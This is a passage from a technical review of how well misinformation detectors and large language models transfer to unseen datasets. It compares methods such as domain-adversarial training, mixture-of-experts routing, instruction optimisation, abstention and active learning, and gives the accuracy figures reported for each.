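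The few-shot prompts included six labelled examples, three real and three fake, and their effect depended on which dataset they came from. On Isot, Llama3-8B scored 0.73 with instructions alone, 0.88 with examples from Isot, and 0.63 with examples from other datasets. The effect of examples from other datasets also varied by model. In the cross-dataset test, they lowered Llama3-8B's median from 0.745 to 0.705, left Qwen3-32B's almost unchanged, and raised Zephyr-7B's from 0.615 to 0.65.

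Scores also depend partly on which examples happen to be drawn for the prompt. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, Dell'Oglio and colleagues tried three different sets of six example texts for each dataset, leaving the models' parameters unchanged. Most scores barely changed, but on Cidii, Qwen3-32B had a mean of 0.82 and a median of 0.92. Together with the reported range, these figures imply that two sets gave scores of about 0.92 and the third only about 0.61.

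Choosing examples that resemble the text to be judged recovers some of the loss. Each model received the six training examples whose vectors were closest to that of the text, instead of six random ones. Qwen3-32B rose from 0.87 to 0.97 on Cidii. Llama3-8B rose from 0.75 to 0.89 on the Notre-Dame dataset but fell from 0.72 to 0.60 on Politifact. On the balanced set drawn from all ten datasets, only Zephyr-7B gained, from 0.55 to 0.71. The pool of examples also included 200 labelled texts from each test dataset, so the method helps developers who already have some labels from the new domain more than those who have none.

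### Disagreement among current models

Newer models still differ from one another. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared how several models and two human annotators judged whether claims had support. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator accepted, because it was stricter about overstatement, while Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient than the other models. The annotators agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled, so some borderline cases have no clear answer.

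Models can also reach similar verdicts for different reasons. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compared how GPT-5, Qwen3-32B and Claude Opus 4.7 reasoned about false scientific claims. The models agreed only moderately on which fallacy a claim contained. Between 10% and 19% of their lines of reasoning matched those of human fact-checkers, although the study accepted 80% to 87% as valid. A change in the evidence could therefore change one model's verdict but not another's.

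The largest comparison comes from Lenz, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it runs a fact-checking platform. Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, gave 997 recent claims from Lenz users to five models with web search: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. Each model chose one of five verdicts from "true" to "false". All five agreed on 37% of the claims. They differed by one step, such as "true" against "mostly true", on 40%, and by two or more steps on 23%. The claims that received both "true" and "false" made up 3% of the total.

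The models again differed in how often they rated claims "true", with Gemini doing so for 60% of the claims and Sonar for only 32%. The study has no correct answers to compare these ratings with, so it cannot show which model rated too many claims "true". Some of the disagreements on the five-point scale would also disappear if the models could choose only true or false.

Human fact-checkers disagree as well. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a study of 188 posts in which Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Disagreement between models therefore does not prove that they are worse than people, but it does matter to a user who asks only one of them. In the Lenz study, the models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers, so users could learn little from one model's confidence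 about whether another model would disagree.

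## Training methods meant to transfer

Researchers have designed several training methods to help detectors lose less accuracy on new datasets. Their papers use "cross-domain" and "generalization" for different tests. In strict transfer, the detector is given nothing from the new dataset before the test. In adaptation, it is first given part of that dataset, such as unlabelled posts, a few hundred labelled ones or the whole training set. Tah and colleagues report both kinds of result for HybridNet under one heading, "Cross-Data Generalization". *Where Detectors Fail* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "generalization" to mean similar accuracy across the nine subject areas of Weibo21, a Chinese dataset in which every area supplies training data.

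*Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains...* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of transfer with adaptation. It uses three collections of stories, one each on politics, entertainment and COVID-19. In the transfer test, each detector was trained on two collections and tested on the third. In the adaptation test, it was also trained on the third collection's training data. The table gives F1 averaged over the three collections.

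| Detector | With the new collection's training data | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| DAUD | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| MMHT | 90.3 | 72.1 |
| UPDATE | 86.0 | 57.9 |
| M3FEND | 85.3 | 64.2 |
| EDD | 83.9 | 66.1 |
| REAL-FND | 74.9 | 70.5 |
| EANN | 66.1 | 55.1 |

All seven detectors were built for use across domains, and all seven did worse without the new collection's data. Their ranking also changed. UPDATE beat REAL-FND by 11 points with that data but trailed it by more than 12 without it. A developer who used the first column to choose a detector for a new subject could easily pick one of the worst.

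### Removing clues to the source

EANN (event adversarial neural network), a 2018 detector for posts with images, brought domain-adversarial training to this field. One part of the network turns a post into features, and a classifier uses them to predict whether the post is false. A second classifier uses the same features to predict which news event the post is about. Training improves the second classifier while changing the features to make the event harder to predict. The features therefore lose information specific to one event, such as a name that appeared only in reports of one hostage-taking.

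The loss for the part that produces the features is:

loss = L(truth) − c × L(event)

L(truth) and L(event) are the cross-entropy losses of the true-or-false classifier and the event classifier, and c sets the strength of the second term. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the total partly by raising the event classifier's loss. In practice, a gradient reversal layer sits between the features and the event classifier. It passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradients by −c during backpropagation.

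Suppose one weight controls how strongly the word "Sydney" affects the features, and for one post its slope is −0.5 for the truth loss and −0.8 for the event loss. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary training would raise the weight by 0.05. The combined slope is the truth slope minus c times the event slope. With c = 1, it is −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so the weight falls by 0.03. Training reduces the word's influence because the word helps more to identify the event than to judge the post. With c = 0.5, the combined slope is −0.1 and the weight rises by 0.01, so the result depends on a setting that developers must choose without seeing the new dataset.

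This method tries to lower the divergence term in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, so it cannot fix labels that conflict between datasets. It also removes only the differences among events in the training data, and a new event may differ from them in other ways.

These methods have had modest results. In Yang and colleagues' strict test, EANN's F1 was between 52 and 58, depending on the subject. A newer adversarial method, CADA, also aligns true posts with true ones and false posts with false ones across domains. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Framework with Automated Decision Rule Optimization for Cross-Domain Misinformation Detection*, tested it on Weibo21, training on some subject areas and testing on another. CADA averaged 64.5% accuracy, while always choosing the more common label in each area would average about 63% if the test posts keep the dataset's proportions.

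Yang and colleagues' DAUD adds information about readers. A language model first summarises each story's style, sentiment, structure, logic and sources. It then writes a profile of each user, predicts which past stories that user reposted, and rewrites the profile until the predictions match the user's actual reposts. From the profiles it generates further likely reposts and comments. A trained network then filters out information specific to one domain and combines the rest into a verdict. Removing the language model's contributions lowered performance in the strict test by 4% to 7%, and removing the component that aligns the original features with the generated ones lowered it by 9% to 10%.

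DAUD scored 74.8 without target data, well above the 56.2 that GPT-4o mini averaged on the same three collections. But GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and DAUD's advantage comes partly from user activity, which exists only after people start sharing a story. DAUD also relies on users who were active in both the old and new domains. Yang and colleagues leave the case without such users to future work.

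### Sending posts to different experts

A mixture of experts preserves the differences between domains and is designed to use them. Several small networks, called experts, process each post, and a router assigns each expert a weight. In a simplified example, three experts estimate the probability that a post is false as 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5, and the router gives them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The combined probability is 0.63 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.74. The experts and the router are trained together, and ideally each expert learns to specialise in one type of post.

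Feng and colleagues compute the weights as follows:

weights = softmax(W × ReLU([post features; domain vector]))

Each subject area has its own domain vector, a list of numbers learned during training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W is a learned matrix, and softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. This kind of router needs a post's subject area as input, and it has no learned vector for a new one. Feng and colleagues use their router only to train a smaller network that works without it. MERMAID, a text detector built on DeBERTa, avoids the problem by routing each post according to its content.

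MERMAID is the best evidence that such a design can help on unseen data. In the leave-one-dataset-out test of Dell'Oglio and colleagues, it scored highest among the fully trained models on six of the ten datasets, including one tie. Its median score was 0.645, compared with 0.60 for DeBERTa alone and 0.77 for zero-shot Qwen3-32B.

MERMAID is designed for new topics, but it succeeded mostly on familiar ones. Its accuracy beat the baseline, the share of the larger class, by 17 to 24 points on Celebrity, Horne, Isot and Politifact. These datasets all collect articles on general news, gossip or US politics, mostly from 2015 to 2017, so the other training datasets contained similar material. MERMAID beat the baseline by five points on the dataset about the Notre-Dame fire and by one point on the dataset about the war in Syria. It scored below the baseline on the datasets about Islamic issues and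 COVID-19.

MERMAID's router also needs a lot of data. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, MERMAID trained on between about 27,000 and 71,000 texts. In the mixed test, where all detectors had only 200 labelled texts from each dataset, its median score was 0.67, compared with 0.85 for DeBERTa. MERMAID scored 0.25 on Cidii, even though the training data included texts from Cidii, while DeBERTa scored 0.94.

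Dell'Oglio and colleagues traced this to routing collapse, in which the router sends nearly everything to one expert. They measured it with entropy and the coefficient of variation. Entropy, which is near zero when the router puts almost all its weight on one expert for a given text, was below 0.2 on nine of the ten datasets and 0.78 on LIAR-PLUS. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the experts' total weights divided by their mean, and it is high when a few experts receive most of the weight. It ranged from 1.6 to 3.0, and a router that sent every text to the same one of ten experts would score 3.0.

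When Dell'Oglio and colleagues doubled the texts per dataset from 200 to 400, MERMAID's score rose from 0.47 to 0.68 on Celebrity and from 0.52 to 0.82 on Cidii, but fell from 0.92 to 0.85 on Isot and from 0.64 to 0.54 on a balanced mixture of all the datasets. They infer that the experts need data that is uniform enough for them to specialise. Their routing measurements come from the test on the mixture, so they do not show whether specialisation caused the better scores on unseen datasets.

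Uneven data causes similar trouble in Weibo21, which has 2,615 posts of society news and 236 of science news. Feng and colleagues found that two other mixture-of-experts detectors did well in the large subject areas and much worse in small ones. They built a version of the dataset in which the largest area is only 1.27 times the size of the smallest. Their measure of how unevenly their own detector performs across areas fell by 37.7% on this version.

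### Training on several kinds of falsehood

SNIFFER failed on XFacta partly because some falsehoods were missing from its training data. In *TRUST-VL*, Yan, Qi and colleagues (2025) tried to fill that gap by training one model on false text, altered images and out-of-context images together. They collected posts from four labelled datasets and had GPT-4o write out the steps of a fact-check for each, such as describing the picture, examining the text and comparing the evidence. Where GPT-4o's conclusion disagreed with the label, they revised the prompt with hints based on the correct answer. They used the resulting 198,253 worked examples to fine-tune a version of LLaVA with a 13-billion-parameter language model.

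They also added a component that extracts different visual details depending on the question. Answering a question about an edited face depends on small irregularities in the skin and lighting, while answering one about context depends on the whole scene. Without this component, accuracy on edited faces fell from 88.5% to 72.8%.

The table compares TRUST-VL with SNIFFER and two prompted OpenAI models. TRUST-VL was trained on data from the first four datasets but not the last three.

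| Dataset | Kind of falsehood | TRUST-VL | o1 | GPT-4o | SNIFFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | Mixed | 87.3% | 83.9% | 83.1% | 51.4% |
| Factify2 | False text | 99.5% | 96.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| DGM4, faces | Altered image | 88.5% | 50.1% | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| NewsCLIPpings | Out-of-context image | 90.4% | 86.8% | 86.5% | 88.9% |
| MOCHEG | False text | 82.8% | 81.5% | 77.0% | 53.8% |
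| Fakeddit, manipulated | Altered image | 82.5% | 73.3% | 73.5% | 53.5% |
| VERITE | Out-of-context image | 73.8% | 71.8% | 67.5% | 72.5% |

TRUST-VL's average lead over o1 is 12 points on the four familiar datasets and 4 points on the three new ones. Each new test set has 400 posts, so TRUST-VL's leads on MOCHEG and VERITE amount to five and eight posts. Its lead on manipulated Fakeddit images is more reliable, at 37 posts.

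Broader training made TRUST-VL useful for more kinds of falsehood than SNIFFER. TRUST-VL scored above 82% on MOCHEG and Fakeddit, where SNIFFER scored close to chance. On VERITE, which tests SNIFFER's own task, the two differ by only five posts. Training on more kinds of falsehood apparently did little to help the model recognise new examples of the kind SNIFFER already handled.

MUSE and the training-free MAD-Sherlock also transferred better to VERITE, both reaching about 80% on its true and out-of-context pairs. The comparison is approximate because Yan and colleagues tested on a subset of VERITE.

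All three new datasets contain kinds of falsehood that TRUST-VL was trained on. In a smaller experiment, Yan and colleagues trained separate copies of LLaVA, each on 60,000 examples of a single kind. These copies did well on their own kind and poorly on the others, while a copy trained on a mixture of the same size did better across all three. Broad training therefore works by covering kinds of falsehood in advance, so a developer still has to anticipate which kinds will appear.

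### Tuning the instructions across subjects

MARO, a system by Li and colleagues, is training-free in the strict sense because it leaves the language model's parameters unchanged, but it uses labelled posts to improve the model's instructions. It handles text and readers' comments. Copies of the model generate reports on the post's language, the comments and evidence from Google and Wikipedia. Another copy reads each report and generates questions about what it left out. A final copy applies a written decision rule to reach a verdict.

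The search for a good rule imitates transfer. Li and colleagues took 100 labelled posts from each available subject area and built 500 practice tasks. In each task, the model judges a post from one area after seeing solved examples from other areas. The search then runs as follows:

1. The model applies a hand-written rule to all the practice tasks, and the system records its accuracy.
2. A language model reads the best rules so far with their accuracies and writes a new one.
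3. The system tests the new rule on the same tasks and keeps it if it beats the previous best.
4. The search ends after ten failures in a row or 500 rounds in total, and the system returns the three best rules.

With GPT-3.5 as the underlying model, MARO averaged 72.6% accuracy on Weibo21 subject areas from which it had no practice posts. Without the rule search it averaged 66.9%, and GPT-3.5 with the same search tools averaged 64.7%. When Li and colleagues removed the cross-subject practice tasks, MARO averaged 68.4%, so practising transfer helped. The practice used about 800 labelled posts from older subjects and none from the new one.

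MARO's score depends far more on the choice of model than on the search for better rules, which raised GPT-3.5's average by less than six points. Averaged over five of the nine subject areas, MARO scored 56% with Llama-3.1-8B, 74% with GPT-3.5 and 86% with either Llama-3.1-405B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Some of the rules resemble the shortcuts that trained detectors learn. One was to answer "fake" if the text used emotionally charged language or a sensational headline, and it was right on 65.7% of practice tasks. Another was to judge a post by its outlet's record of accuracy, and it was right on 55.3%. The optimiser keeps rules that score well on older subjects, and a writing style that signals falsehood on Weibo may not do so elsewhere. All nine areas also share a platform and a labelling process, so the test covers little beyond a change of subject. Li and colleagues found that MARO did better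 when the old and new subjects used similar words.

### Learning when to give no answer

A detector that cannot judge an unfamiliar post could pass it to a person. Ordinary detectors do this badly because they can be confident when they are wrong, as DeBERTa was on its own training domains. In *SAFE-MR*, Ni (2026) trains a detector to judge separately whether a post is false and whether the available evidence is enough to decide.

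SAFE-MR first has a language model split the post into individual claims. A trained network links each claim to evidence that supports or refutes it and gives more weight to reliable sources. It counts copies of one report as a single source. The detector then produces a probability p that the post is false and an estimate s of whether the evidence suffices. It measures its uncertainty about the verdict with entropy:

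u = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when p is 0.5 and approaches 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. SAFE-MR answers only if s is at least 0.52 and the entropy u is at most 0.38. The limit on entropy means that it must give one answer a probability of about 93% or more.

Ni altered evidence during training to teach the detector to recognize sufficient evidence. Removing the decisive items should lower s by at least 0.2, so a drop from 0.8 to only 0.7 adds a loss of 0.1. Adding irrelevant pages should change neither s nor the verdict. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the labels for 3,000 bundles of evidence, and people reviewed them. A second person checked a sample of 600 and agreed with the first on 82%, so the labels are somewhat uncertain.

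The table shows macro-F1 when SAFE-MR has to give an answer for every post. The second row shows a detector with the same inputs and CLIP version but without the new components.

| Detector | NewsCLIPpings | VERITE | XFacta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MR | 91.2% | 75.8% | 85.2% |
| Same base, without the new components | 89.0% | 70.9% | 80.4% |

Only the VERITE result is close to strict transfer. SAFE-MR trained on 100,000 NewsCLIPpings pairs, and XFacta's 240 development posts supplied some of the evidence bundles. It did not train on any VERITE posts, though Ni used all of them to work out the rules for annotators. SAFE-MR's accuracy on VERITE was 77.4%, while always answering "false" would score 66.2%. The training-free systems MAD-Sherlock and DEFAME scored about six to eight points higher than SAFE-MR.

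Ni also compares SAFE-MR with eight published detectors, including MUSE, SNIFFER and FRAUD-Net. Ni ran all eight but does not state whether each was trained only on NewsCLIPpings or retrained for each test. That choice could change the scores considerably. SNIFFER scores 74.0% on XFacta here but 56.1% in Xiao and colleagues' comparison, which uses the same 2,160 posts. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how well these detectors transfer.

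To test abstention, Ni presented 200 posts from each dataset nine times each, with intact, missing, irrelevant, conflicting or misleading evidence. When SAFE-MR answered only the 80% of cases it ranked as safest, 8.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 13.8% when cases were ranked by ordinary confidence. When only 60% of cases were answered, the error rates were 5.5% and 9.0%.

These figures fit poorly with SAFE-MR's other results. Its accuracy averaged 78.1% over the nine conditions, or about 22 errors per 100 cases. The 80 cases it kept would contain about 7 of those errors, leaving 15 among the 20 it set aside. That is an error rate of 75%, while guessing between two answers should be wrong only about half the time. The sufficiency score may identify cases in which misleading evidence led to the wrong verdict. If so, it would be more useful for correcting answers than for withholding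 them.

Abstaining also leaves unfamiliar posts unclassified, so people have to assess them. The benefit depends on s remaining reliable on new data, which Ni does not assume. Two thirds of the test posts came from datasets that had contributed to training.

### Adapting with a few hundred labels

So far, training on labels from the new dataset has raised accuracy more than any method that does without them. Yang and colleagues found that DAUD beat the next best detector by less than 3 points in strict transfer, but gained 18 points when the new dataset's training data was added. Dell’Oglio and colleagues found that MERMAID's design raised DeBERTa's median on unseen datasets by 4.5 points. When DeBERTa instead trained on 200 texts from each dataset, including the one under test, its median rose by 25 points.

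Tah and colleagues designed HybridNet to need fewer labels. Gemma 3 first writes three comparisons of a post's picture, caption and web evidence, which it combines badly on its own. A pretrained network turns each comparison into a vector. A small classifier with about 5.4 million parameters takes these vectors and the features of an ordinary trained detector, such as FRAUD-Net, and learns from labelled posts how much weight to give each. After the verdict, Gemma lists reasons for and against it.

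HybridNet also selects which posts people should label. It starts with a random 10% of the training posts. In each round, the classifier and the ordinary detector score the unlabelled posts, and people label only those on which both have high entropy. With 30% of the NewsCLIPpings labels, HybridNet scored 90.3%. FRAUD-Net scored 88.1% with the same posts and 86.9% with the same number of random ones, so the choice of posts added 1.2 points and Gemma's comparisons added 2.2. With all the labels, HybridNet's lead over FRAUD-Net shrank to 0.8 points.

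To test transfer, Tah and colleagues trained HybridNet on half of the NewsCLIPpings training pairs and tested it on IFND, which contains false stories from fact-checking sources, and TamperedNews, which contains manipulated news items.

| Share of the new training data used | IFND | TamperedNews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 64.2% |
| 25% | 88.2% | 85.5% |
| 45% | 90.4% | 88.2% |
| All | 93.2% | 90.8% |

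Only the first row measures strict transfer, and the result is weak, partly because neither dataset supplies retrieved evidence. Two of Gemma's three comparisons need a retrieved picture or text, so HybridNet was missing much of its input as well as working on new data.

A quarter of the training data, only about 625 posts for IFND and 525 for TamperedNews, was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The experiment does not show how much the earlier training on NewsCLIPpings contributed, because Tah and colleagues report no results for a detector trained from scratch on the same posts. Such a detector might also do well if the new datasets contain shortcuts as easy as those in NewsCLIPpings.

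The real number of labels is also higher, because HybridNet tunes its settings on a full labelled validation set, which has about 1,300 posts in each of the two new datasets. If Tah and colleagues tuned it the same way on these datasets, the 25% result required roughly 1,900 labelled posts for IFND and 1,800 for TamperedNews. A newsroom could collect that many for a lasting subject such as vaccines, but probably not in the first days of a breaking story.
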